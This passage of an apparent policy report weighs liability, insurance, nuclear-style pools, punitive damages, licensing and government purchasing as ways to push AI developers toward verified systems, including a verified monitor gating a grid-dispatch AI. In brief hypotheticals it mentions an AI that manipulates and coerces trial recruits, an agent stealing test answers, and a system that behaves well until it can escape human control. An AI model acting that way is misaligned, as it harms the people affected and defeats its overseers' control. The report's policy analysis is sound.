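| $100 million | 31 | 42.1 | Test |
| $2 billion | 50 | 44 | Verify |
| $5 billion | 60 | 45 | Verify |

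The table assumes that the insurer charges much less for a verified system. Under full cover, the company will choose verification only if the discount exceeds $30 million, the extra cost of verifying. If the insurer can't tell the two versions apart and charges $50 million for either, the company would pay $60 million in total with testing and $90 million with verification, so it tests. A company with $5 billion of its own would verify if it had no insurance, but under this flat premium it would test too. Economists call this loss of care moral hazard.

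### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the answer, gives examples of both outcomes. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal safety agency did. Cyber insurers, however, have supplied lawyers who hid damaging information about customers' security. An insurer can save money by preventing either the harm or the payout. Strict liability makes preventing payouts less profitable because it leaves lawyers less to argue about.

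Insurers work hardest at prevention when a few large customers buy very large policies. In the pollution studies Trout reviews, insurance sometimes seems to increase small, frequent releases, but it reduces catastrophic ones such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. An insurer's ownership also affects its incentive to prevent accidents. A mutual, which belongs to its policyholders, gains directly from any accident it prevents, whereas an insurer in a competitive market may pay to make a customer safer and then lose that customer to a cheaper rival.

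The best evidence comes from nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells liability cover to American plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects each site and charges more where it finds problems. A 1981 study used insurers' premiums to calculate that the insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

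Insurers do much worse with unforeseen dangers. Before September 2001, they typically included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Frontier AI probably poses both foreseen and unforeseen risks, so the nuclear record is encouraging only for the foreseen ones.

Trout doubts that AI developers take too little care mainly because they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. The race for market share, safety research that helps competitors as much as the company paying for it, and overconfident founders all seem more important. Trout doesn't think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if his company had to keep $20 billion in cash. This is an intuition rather than a finding, but if it's right, a law that only made developers able to pay would change little. Insurance might still help, because an overconfident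 founder would have to pay a premium every year.

The recommended law would cover only the few frontier developers. Each would have to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes, with no exclusion for failures of critical infrastructure or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The law would also bar captives (insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company), because a captive would not assess the risk independently. A broader law requiring about $100 million of cover from many companies would achieve little, as in the table.

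Insurers may not want to sell the larger policies. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects annual premiums of 6 to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and probably no sellers far beyond $500 million. Trout proposes that governments encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool if the developers don't. At 6%, $2 billion of cover would still cost $120 million a year, six times the insurer's expected payout for the tested system in the example. That premium would end many useful products, including verified ones that couldn't get a large discount.

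The discount is the weakest part of the plan for encouraging verification. Trout accepts that insurers may be unable to judge an individual developer's technology and may instead set premiums by the company's size and industry. Such premiums would discourage deployment but give companies no reason to verify the systems they deploy.

Insurers could avoid this problem by refusing to cover systems that lack specified protections, just as cyber insurers often require a second login step. If the law required insurance, developers would in effect need a license from a private insurer. Insurers would also have more reason to be strict than an independent verification organization funded by fees, because they would lose money on the bad systems they accepted.

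### What insurers covered in 2026

In 2026 insurers were mostly trying to avoid AI risk. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI that insurers were asking state regulators to let them use. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) from a general liability policy. A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third excludes injury and damage from the part of the policy that covers products and completed work.

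By August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, and no standard state-regulated product replaced the lost cover, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). That omission can favor the customer, since courts tend to read ambiguous policies against the insurer, but a victim may have to wait for compensation while the customer and insurer dispute coverage.

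The exclusions kept spreading in the fall. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, found them in errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, as well as in general liability policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk, said that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). There was already little cover for catastrophes. Trout concluded in 2025 that existing policies almost certainly excluded failures of critical infrastructure.

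The effect of an exclusion depends on the company's wealth. A company that can pay $5 billion bears the whole risk itself and has a strong reason to verify, while one with $2 billion goes back to comparing 30 with 42.

The standard clauses also depend on whether generative AI caused the harm, however safe the system was. The maker of the warehouse robot might keep its cover because the detector only classifies images, but lose it after switching to a language model for planning routes, even with a proof for the controller. It is unclear whether any insurer gave a discount for verification in 2026. Underwriters would struggle to calculate a discount if they still need the kind of evidence that Kenneally's company hopes to sell.

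### Pooled funds and a limit on liability

Since 1957, the United States has had a scheme for nuclear accidents too large for one company to pay for. Utilities would not build the first commercial nuclear plants without insurance, which insurers would not provide. The Price–Anderson Act capped what the industry could owe and channeled liability to the plant operator, so that victims did not have to work out which supplier was at fault.

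As of July 2025, a nuclear operator had to carry $500 million of private insurance for each site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calculates that, with 95 reactors in the pool, the two layers come to $15.5 billion, and that a 5% surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider whether victims need further relief.

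The scheme paid promptly in its one serious test, the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half the insurance then available in the first layer. Operators have never had to pay the much larger sums in the second layer, so it is unknown whether they would do so readily.

A pool like this compensates victims but can weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. If ten AI developers agreed to split the cost of any $5 billion accident equally, the company in the example would owe only $500 million for its own accident, so it would compare $15 million for testing with $40.5 million for verification. The pool would pay victims in full, but the company would have less reason to verify than it had without a pool. It would also owe a share of its competitors' accidents, but its choice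 wouldn't affect those.

Members of a pool could police one another, since each pays for the others' mistakes. Nuclear operators were slow to do so. Congress created their shared layer in 1975, but according to Trout they formed a mutual and an effective industry watchdog only after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums in advance. That watchdog later forced out two senior executives at a plant owner by giving the regulator damaging information. Developers who want a pool for AI should therefore pay into it every year, at rates that depend on how safe their systems are.

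An AI pool would also have far fewer members than the nuclear pool. Five developers would have to contribute $3 billion each to match the second nuclear layer, and they would owe the money just after an accident that might have frightened away their investors.

The cap is the most disputed part of the act. Critics call it an unjustified subsidy because the industry escapes the full cost of a major accident, while supporters say it assures victims of compensation that ordinary lawsuits might provide more slowly or not at all (Congressional Research Service, 2018). Weil thinks a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims, not to prevent catastrophes. Trout would accept a cap for AI if it were high enough, because beyond some level, higher damages probably wouldn't make developers much more careful. In the example, any cap above $3.3 billion preserves the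 incentive to verify, but only for a company with the money or insurance to pay.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have become too large for the developer to pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. For example, suppose an AI running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates them into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The developer would compensate them and also pay for the risk it took by deploying a system that would deceive and coerce people.

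Suppose the company with $2 billion has 20 near misses for every catastrophe, and that verification prevents both in the same proportion. A catastrophe would leave $3 billion unpaid, so the court adds a twentieth of that, $150 million, to the damages for each near miss. The tested system has a 20% annual chance of a near miss, which adds $30 million to the company's expected costs. The verified system has a 2% chance, which adds $3 million. The company is again comparing $60 million for the tested system with $45 million for the verified one, even though it still couldn't pay for a catastrophe.

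This works only if near misses are common. Weil calculates that if there were 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, courts could charge for harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there were ten, the limit would be only ten times that loss. If the largest insurable loss is $20 billion, these limits are $20 trillion and $200 billion. At an assumed $10 million per death, a disaster that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, which is half the first limit and 50 times the second.

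A developer might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. Suppose a $1 million patch stops nine-tenths of the near misses but does nothing about the larger risk. The company's expected cost with testing falls to $34 million, and it no longer verifies. The court could correct for this by multiplying the next award by ten, but it probably wouldn't know what the patch had done. The AI's own behavior could also reduce near misses without reducing the larger risk. Weil warns that a more aware system might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. Developers would also have a reason to conceal near misses.

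The law is also an obstacle, because American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and have no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. A statute could change this, but the Supreme Court has held that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages satisfy the Constitution, and the compensatory damages for a near miss are small. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, the court would also have to estimate how likely similar agents were to do something far worse, and any error in that estimate would change the award proportionally.

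### Catastrophes that leave nobody to sue

Liability can't deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would leave no working courts or no living claimants. Suppose testing leaves a one-in-10,000 annual chance of such a catastrophe and verification removes it. The company's expected damages are the same either way, because it would never pay any. Its executives would be among the victims, so they have a personal reason to be careful. But they may weigh only their own losses, or believe a less careful competitor would take the same risk if they didn't.

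Insurance doesn't solve this problem for extinction, since no insurer would pay the claim. Trout argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. This is plausible for a verified containment system, which would stop an agent from stealing test answers and from doing something much worse. It's less plausible for an AI that behaves well until nobody can stop it, because it would cause no smaller catastrophes for an insurer to worry about.

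Trout also suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort, charge developers in advance for uninsurable risks and spend the money on safety. Collecting the charge wouldn't require a working court after the harm occurred. But it would in effect be a tax based on officials' estimate of the risk, which they couldn't check against past claims.

A country that relied on liability alone would therefore let companies decide whether to take its worst risks, though they will never have to pay for the harm. To prevent a catastrophe, somebody outside the company has to be able to stop a system before it runs. Weil regards liability as the best tool for most AI policy problems, but he would consider requiring official approval, as the FDA does for new drugs, if smaller accidents are unlikely to give warning of a catastrophe.

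## Licensing AI that controls critical infrastructure

The checks a licensing authority can usefully make depend on whether the license is for building an AI system, selling it, or using it for a particular job.

### Permission to build, sell or use

A development license is issued before the model is trained, so the regulator can judge only the developer's plans, such as how the company will protect the model from theft and when it will halt the training run. A regulator that licenses sales can test the finished model, but customers may use a general model in thousands of ways that no one tested. A license to use covers one system doing one job in one place. The applicant is usually the operator, such as the company that runs a power grid, and inspectors can ask what would happen if the system made its worst possible mistake there.

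Aviation authorities separately approve the design of an aircraft and the airline that flies it, and the pilots need their own licenses.

Licenses to use AI in critical infrastructure are the best suited to a requirement for proof. A system that dispatches power can take only a few kinds of action, such as raising or lowering a power station's output. Engineers defined the physical limits long before AI was considered for the job. For example, a 50 Hz grid has to stay close to 50 Hz, and a power line that carries too much current overheats and sags. There are few operators, they can't move their grids abroad, and they already answer to a regulator, so a government could add the proof requirement to a permission they already need.

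Licensing also fills a gap that liability leaves, because a blackout costs millions of people a little each and few of them will sue.

"Critical infrastructure" also includes systems that are nearly as hard to specify as a chatbot. For example, nobody has an equation for which emergency call a dispatcher should answer first. The case for demanding proof is therefore strongest for pumps, trains and generators.

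### How rail, aviation and nuclear regulators treat proof

Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since October 1998. Engineers wrote its safety-critical software with the B method, which *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020) describes. They first state mathematically what the program must do, then rewrite that statement in steps until it is detailed enough to translate into code. At each step a tool generates proof obligations, which are claims that must be true for the new version to do what the previous one required. For example, the first version might require the train to brake whenever it could exceed its speed limit, and a later one might calculate a braking curve from the slope of the track. The engineers would then have to prove that the later version brakes whenever the first would.

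For line 14, the engineers wrote 110,000 lines in B, which became 86,000 lines of ordinary code. In *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) report that nobody had found a bug in it after the proof was complete, either in testing or in more than 20 years of service. Lecomte and colleagues work for ClearSy, which develops the method's main tool, so they have an interest in the result. Still, a serious fault in a busy metro would have been hard to hide for two decades.

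The proofs took a good deal of human work. A typical train-protection program of this kind has about 100,000 lines of B and 23,000 proof obligations. The tool proves 83% of these automatically, leaving roughly 3,900 for people. Engineers also gave it 3,000 extra mathematical rules and had to prove about 450 of them by hand. The proof didn't cover another 110,000 lines of handwritten code in the same project, which were for functions that weren't safety-critical. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) describes a larger controller with 160,000 obligations and calls proof a substantial part of the cost of such projects.

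The customer, the Paris transport operator RATP, demanded formal methods for line 14 of the Métro. No regulation required them. EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, "highly recommends" formal methods at its two highest safety levels and recommends them at the two below.

That demand also changed what suppliers built for other customers. Siemens adapted the line 14 product for many other metro lines, according to *Programming in B* (Leuschel, 2024). Alstom's competing system, also written in B, was running on more than 100 metros by 2020 and had about a quarter of the market for radio-based train control. Both companies reuse their existing models wherever they can, so some later customers presumably got proved software without asking for it.

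The standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, sets objectives for checking a program, and its supplement DO-333 lets manufacturers meet some of them with a proof instead of a test. Some tests on the real hardware are still necessary. A manufacturer therefore gains from a proof only if it costs less than the tests it replaces or brings some other benefit. Airbus gained such a benefit from the verified compiler CompCert, which improved the worst-case running time of some Airbus software by 12%, according to *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025).

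A nuclear reactor may have four identical protection channels so that it stays protected if one fails, but regulators worry that a bug in the channels' common software could disable all four at once. American rules require the applicant to assess this possibility and, where it would defeat a safety function, provide a different means of protection. They don't require a proof that the software meets its specification. The rules have led suppliers to build a second system on different technology, which also guards against a mistake in the specification. A proof would miss such a mistake, and all four channels would follow the same wrong rule.

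Across industries, recommending formal methods seems to have achieved little on its own. Lecomte and colleagues conclude from 25 years of projects that companies adopt them if a standard or a customer requires them, or if they make some process about ten times faster. The standard for cars recommends formal methods and the aircraft standard accepts them, yet they have hardly spread beyond railways. Smart cards are an exception because their security standard requires formal methods at its highest levels. A later version moved the requirement from level 5+ to level 6+, so a supplier aiming for 5+ no longer had to use formal methods.

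These precedents concern programs that people wrote line by line. They are good evidence that a regulator could demand a proof for a safety monitor, but almost no evidence that it could demand one for a neural network.

### A license application for a grid dispatcher

Suppose the company that runs a large island's grid wants an AI to decide every five minutes how much each power station should produce. Proving directly that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be infeasible, so the company puts a verified monitor between the AI and the controls.

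**The world model.** The company supplies equations for the flow of power through each line and for the frequency, which falls when stations produce less than customers use. If the grid suddenly loses ΔP gigawatts, and its reserves make up the loss at a steady rate over T seconds, the frequency drops by about

50 × ΔP × T / (4E) hertz,

where E is the energy stored in the generators still spinning, in gigawatt-seconds. The biggest station produces 1 GW, and the reserves take three seconds. With 50 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, losing that station would take the frequency down by 0.75 Hz to 49.25 Hz. A real application would start from the lowest frequency allowed in normal operation, which is slightly below 50 Hz.

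The specification requires that, after the loss of any one station or line, the frequency stays above 49 Hz and no line carries more than its rated load. To meet the frequency limit, the generators must always store at least 37.5 gigawatt-seconds of energy. The load limit also restricts the AI before anything fails. Two parallel lines, each rated at 1,000 MW, could carry 700 MW each without trouble, but if one failed, the other would have to carry 1,400 MW. The monitor therefore allows no more than 1,000 MW across the two lines combined.

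Suppose that on a windy night, an AI controlling a power grid proposes shutting down several gas plants to save fuel. This would leave only 30 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, and if the biggest station then failed, the grid's frequency would fall to 48.75 Hz. A monitor rejects the plan, and a simple controller keeps enough gas plants running. The verifier has to show that the monitor and controller will keep enough plants running for every plan the AI could propose and every sensor reading within stated ranges.

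If a gas plant takes four hours to start, a plan that is safe at 2 p.m. may leave the simple controller without enough power at 6 p.m. The monitor must therefore also check each of the next four hours against a range of possible demand and wind.

The authority makes a political choice when it decides how many simultaneous failures the monitor must guard against. With 500 lines and 200 generators, the monitor must check 700 single failures, 244,650 pairs and about 57 million combinations of three. An authority that requires checks only for single failures accepts some risk of a blackout when a storm brings down two lines together.

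**Operating conditions.** The license would state the highest demand and air temperature the proof covers, since lines carry less power in hot weather. It would also require the simple controller to take over if sensor readings stop arriving. Inspectors should check most carefully the numbers that save the company money. For example, someone from the regulator should time the reserves, because if the company claimed that they respond in two seconds, the required stored energy would fall from 37.5 to 25 gigawatt-seconds, and many more of the AI's cheap plans would pass.

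**Re-approval.** The company could retrain the AI as often as it liked without re-approval, as with the warehouse robot's route planner, but here it would have to notify the regulator first. If retraining made the AI worse, the company would only spend more on fuel.

A change to the grid is more serious. Suppose a new wind farm connects through a single cable carrying 1.5 GW. The grid now needs 56.25 gigawatt-seconds, and a monitor still set to a maximum loss of 1 GW would accept dangerous plans, even though the AI had not changed. The license should lapse until someone updates the model. Such updates needn't take long. Rail engineers used to take more than six months to check 100,000 items of track and signal data against 1,000 rules by hand. According to Lecomte and colleagues, a tool now does it in minutes once the rules are written formally.

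### An operator who follows unlicensed advice

Suppose the company never applies for a license. Every five minutes, a control room operator asks a general AI agent what to do and types in its answer, so a person is in charge of the grid only formally.

If the law exempts AI that only gives advice, a company can avoid the license by paying someone to carry out that advice, but if the law covers everything that influences a dispatch decision, it also covers weather forecasts and spreadsheets. A better rule would require every command to the grid's controls to pass through the verified monitor, whether a person, a licensed AI or an unlicensed agent chose it. The monitor would reject the plan to shut down the gas plants in all three cases.

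Operators need some way to override the monitor, because its proof doesn't cover every emergency. After a storm has brought down two power lines, for example, an operator may be working by hand with only the agent to consult, and that is when bad advice would do the most damage.

A grid regulator could test whether human operators would notice dangerous recommendations from an AI agent. Airport security agencies test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of weapons into the images they see. The regulator could put operators in a simulator and mix dangerous recommendations in with the agent's real ones. If the operators approved 18 out of 20 dangerous recommendations, the agent would in practice be the controller, and the law should treat it as one. This test would be more useful than asking whether a human had the final say.

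### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most developed rules on AI in infrastructure, but it doesn't create a license. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must manage risks, keep records, and make the system accurate and robust, among other duties, none of which requires a proof.

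Providers of infrastructure AI also assess their own compliance, without an outside body, according to *Article 43*, the European Commission's annotated copy of the provision. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these systems without new legislation, which would bring the rules much closer to licensing. It would first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough competent assessors.

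In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component and delayed the high-risk duties. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply to infrastructure AI from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

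Under the new definition, a component is a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for purposes such as convenience or performance optimization doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The island's dispatcher is an optimization system meant to save fuel, but without a monitor its failure could black out a hospital, so it should count as high-risk. With a monitor that catches every dangerous plan, the dispatcher's failure would arguably endanger nobody, and it would fall outside the high-risk class. The monitor itself is an ordinary program and probably isn't an AI system in the Act's sense. The Act could therefore reward a company for building this safer design by exempting it from the high-risk duties. But a company with a poor, unverified monitor could make the same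 argument, and the Act would not make any authority responsible for checking the monitor beforehand.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, include the example of an AI that forecasts electricity demand to optimize a grid. Under the draft, this AI isn't high-risk because other systems handle the core safety functions. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the final version was due by the end of the year.

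The examples also favor systems that only advise. An AI that predicts outages and warns the control center isn't high-risk, since the operator decides what to do. Neither is one that forecasts imbalances under human supervision, even though the Commission accepts that its errors could affect the stability of the grid. But the example of an anomaly detector that supports decisions on critical functions, such as load distribution and shutdown, includes no such exclusion, so the detector seems to be high-risk. A developer could struggle to tell which description fits its product.

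The woman with the general agent would probably be exempt as long as she types in the commands herself. If the agent submitted them, the exemption would be harder to claim, because the draft extends to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The grid company could then become the legal provider of a high-risk system that somebody else built. The agent's developer would normally have to supply documents and technical access, but under the 2026 regulation it owes neither if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, and most developers will presumably include such a statement.

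### American rules

An industry body called NERC writes mandatory reliability standards for the US grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Operators must stay within limits on frequency and line loading whatever software they use, and they must have certified staff in the control room. An AI agent advising those staff would not need a certificate. Federal guidance on AI in industrial control systems is advisory.

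The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) set up a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order's section on frontier models explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing for "the development, publication, release, or distribution of new AI models".

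That list does not include use, so an energy regulator with its own powers from Congress could still set conditions on AI in control rooms without contradicting the order. The need for such conditions may grow, because the order also tells agencies to help infrastructure operators, including rural hospitals and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools and, where appropriate, the powerful models themselves. This help is meant for defense against hackers, but staff at a small utility that receives a model may also ask it about other things.

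### Licensing the general model itself

Two proposals would require developers to seek approval for general models, regardless of how customers plan to use them. Aguirre's, the stricter of the two, sorts systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best.

| Tier | Systems covered | Needed before training | Needed before deployment |
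|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees such a limit, plus controllability, a permanent kill switch, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
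| RT-4 | Also above 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

An expert-level AI grid dispatcher is autonomous and intelligent but not general, so it belongs in RT-2 and needs a safety case. A mediocre dispatcher that runs without supervision belongs in RT-1, where a safety case isn't always required, though it may well be the more dangerous of the two. An authority could still require a safety case based on the intended use, and for infrastructure that discretion would matter more than the tiers.

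The tiers handle the woman's adviser better. A highly capable general agent belongs in RT-3, so its developer would need approval before training it, and she couldn't lawfully get an unlicensed one from a developer subject to the same rules. But nobody can guarantee a general agent's alignment with human values, or even define it formally, so for now RT-3 amounts to a ban on deployment. Aguirre wants to keep such systems from being built until developers can control them, and would accept that result. A government that wanted general agents on the market under supervision would need a different test.

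In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposes regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would have to test models above some threshold of computing power. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorizes and inspects. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release on those four grounds only. This power is broader than the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

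The proposal works like a license to sell. A grid regulator would learn something from it about whether an agent might attack the grid, but very little about whether the agent's advice on running a grid is good. The comparison with the FAA is also weaker than it sounds, because an aircraft has a known purpose and detailed standards for nearly every part, and its manufacturer can earn certification credit for a proof. Amodei asks for tests and audits, which is realistic for a general model but gives no advantage to a developer who can prove something about its system.

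Amodei also acknowledges that the most powerful systems may become more like nuclear materials than aircraft, perhaps soon, and might then need stricter rules. Even with strict rules for models, the island's company would need its own license, because a model could pass every general test and still be bad at dispatching.

### Delay

Requiring a license can lead to deaths or financial losses by keeping a safer system out of use. Suppose a blackout on an island would cost $5 billion, and the chance of one each year is 2% under the present controls. An AI dispatcher would lower that chance to 1% if it works as intended, or raise it to 3% if it has a hidden flaw that only a review would find.

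Over ten years, the expected harm is $500 million from a sound dispatcher that starts immediately and $1.5 billion from a flawed one. With a one-year review that removes any flaw, the expected harm is $550 million, because the old controls stay in place for the first year. The review is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above 5%. According to Amodei, new drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. An eight-year review would leave $900 million of expected harm and be worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw were above 40%. These figures somewhat overstate the value of a review because they assume that nobody would discover the flaw while the dispatcher was in use.

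The length of the review matters a great deal, and a regulator can shorten it. During the review, the AI could run beside the existing controls, with its plans recorded but not carried out. Once the regulator has approved a monitor for one grid, the next applicant could reuse most of the proof, as metro suppliers do. In 2012, New York's transit authority had the safety argument for a subway line's signaling proved, and a second such project two years later took half the effort.

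### Capture by the companies

The companies that know most about a technology usually help write its rules, and they may write them to suit themselves. An established supplier could persuade a regulator to require a particular proof tool in which it has a 20-year lead. Amodei's company would be subject to the regime he proposes, but it could afford compliance far more easily than a small competitor. The computing threshold would, however, exempt most small companies.

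Machine-checked proofs make one kind of favoritism harder, because a proof checker applies the same rules to every applicant. Applicants would instead try to influence the specification, where they might press for a requirement of two seconds instead of three. Publishing the world model and the specification would let competitors and university engineers object, though the regulator might have to withhold details that would help a saboteur. A license should also let applicants choose their proof tool.

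Politicians can also misuse licenses by blocking the products of companies they dislike, so Amodei wants this power confined to named risks, with safeguards against political favoritism. Officials have much less room for such misuse when a license depends on a published limit of 49 Hz than when it depends on their judgment of whether a chatbot is safe.

### Old systems that stay in use

New rules often exempt systems already in use. Under the EU's 2026 regulation, the duties for high-risk systems won't apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same model, so a supplier that sells one grid controller in November 2027 can go on selling identical units for years without meeting the new requirements.

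This gives suppliers a reason to rush products out before 2 December 2027 and then leave them unchanged. A supplier that discovered a dangerous fault in 2029 might hesitate to fix it properly, because a significant redesign would trigger all the duties at once. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but those for private grid companies have none.

A licensing law could end the exemption for everyone on a set date and, until then, let suppliers make urgent safety repairs without losing it. The law would still have to deal with old controllers that contain no AI. If only AI needs a license, an operator can avoid the expense by keeping an unverified 30-year-old program, even if the new system would be safer. Applying the same frequency and load limits to every automatic controller would remove that advantage. But operators would then have to examine a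 lot of old equipment, and customers would pay for the work through their electricity bills.

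## Government purchasing that prefers verified systems

A government can also encourage verification through its purchasing. The Paris transport operator did this when it required formal methods for metro line 14, and suppliers then adapted the same software for other cities. Whether governments could do the same for AI depends on how much they buy, how they word the preference and how long they keep it in place.

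### Four kinds of preference

The strictest design is a minimum requirement, under which an agency rejects any bid for a product that hasn't passed a named check. If no product has passed, the agency has to waive the rule or buy nothing.

A price preference lets unverified products compete but adds a penalty to their price when officials compare bids. With a 20% penalty, officials treat an unverified bid of $100 million as if it were $120 million. A verified bid of $115 million then wins, and the public pays $15 million more than the unverified bid. If the verified bid is $125 million, the unverified one wins despite the penalty. American agencies already favor domestic goods this way, generally by adding 20% or 30% to a foreign bid.

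The extra $15 million may go to profit rather than proofs. If only one company has a verified product, and supplying it costs $105 million, the company can bid $119 million and keep the difference. The preference is therefore most expensive at the start, when verified suppliers have the least competition.

Verification is mostly a fixed cost, so a government's total purchases matter more than any single contract. In the earlier example, verification cost a company an extra $30 million a year. If competition has pushed prices down to cost, a 20% preference lets a verified supplier charge up to $20 million more on each $100 million of sales to the government. The supplier therefore needs at least $150 million of those sales a year to recover the $30 million.

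Under the third design, an agency reserves a share of its contracts, say 10% by value, for verified products. Suppliers know roughly how big that market will be, and the agency can buy everything else as before. The US government reserves some contracts to help small businesses, and it aims to award them 23% of its contract money.

An advance promise to buy suits a product that doesn't exist yet. Suppose an agency promises to buy 200 verified safety monitors for water-treatment plants at $500,000 each, for a total of $100 million. Development would cost $60 million and manufacturing $20 million, so a company sure of success would expect to make $20 million. If the company thinks it has only a 70% chance of success, it expects 0.7 × 80 = $56 million after manufacturing costs, which is less than the cost of development, so it doesn't start. The agency therefore has to offer enough to cover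 the risk of failure as well as the cost of the work.

In 2009, five countries and the Gates Foundation made a promise of this kind, committing $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. Companies already had suitable vaccines in late development, so the case is better evidence that a promise can expand supply than that it can lead to an invention. American agencies face a further obstacle, because they generally can't commit money that Congress hasn't appropriated.

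### The Orange Book

The US Defense Department tried to create a market for verified computers in the 1980s. It had paid contractors to build secure systems, but in the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria and let commercial manufacturers build products that met them. A new center inside the National Security Agency released the criteria, known as the Orange Book for the color of the cover, in August 1983.

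*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the number of evaluations completed in each class. Some products went through more than one evaluation.

| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control who reads their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system records what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | The system enforces labels such as "secret", whatever users want | 28 |
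| B2 | The design follows a formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | The maker argues convincingly that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | The maker proves it, using an approved verification tool | 4 |

At most four products reached the top class, A1, and even that class required a proof only about the design. Early drafts included a class A2, which would have extended the proof to the source code, but engineers could not do this at the time. On one project of about 4,000 lines, specialists verified perhaps two to six lines per working day, and fewer than 200 people had the skills.

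Honeywell's SCOMP was the first system to earn an A1 rating. The company sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When it moved the system to newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with a B3 rating, so Honeywell stopped doing proofs.

In 1981, Digital Equipment, a leading computer manufacturer, began planning a security kernel that would let people with different security clearances share one of its VAX computers. Digital had a research prototype running by 1984, and outside customers began full tests in late 1989. The engineers were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating.

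Lipner, who managed the group, canceled the project in 1990 because he didn't expect enough sales. By then the hardware it ran on was slow and expensive next to Digital's newer machines, and customers were replacing shared computers with individual workstations. To save time, the team had left out Ethernet support, which potential buyers wanted. Export controls would probably have prevented many sales, even to close NATO allies. Digital had plans to fix some of these problems, but Lipner didn't believe sales would ever cover the cost. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers.

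Agencies often asked for strong security when they invited bids, then waived or weakened the requirement. Slow development and evaluation made secure products expensive and out of date, so agencies chose newer, cheaper alternatives. Low sales then pushed the price of secure products up further.

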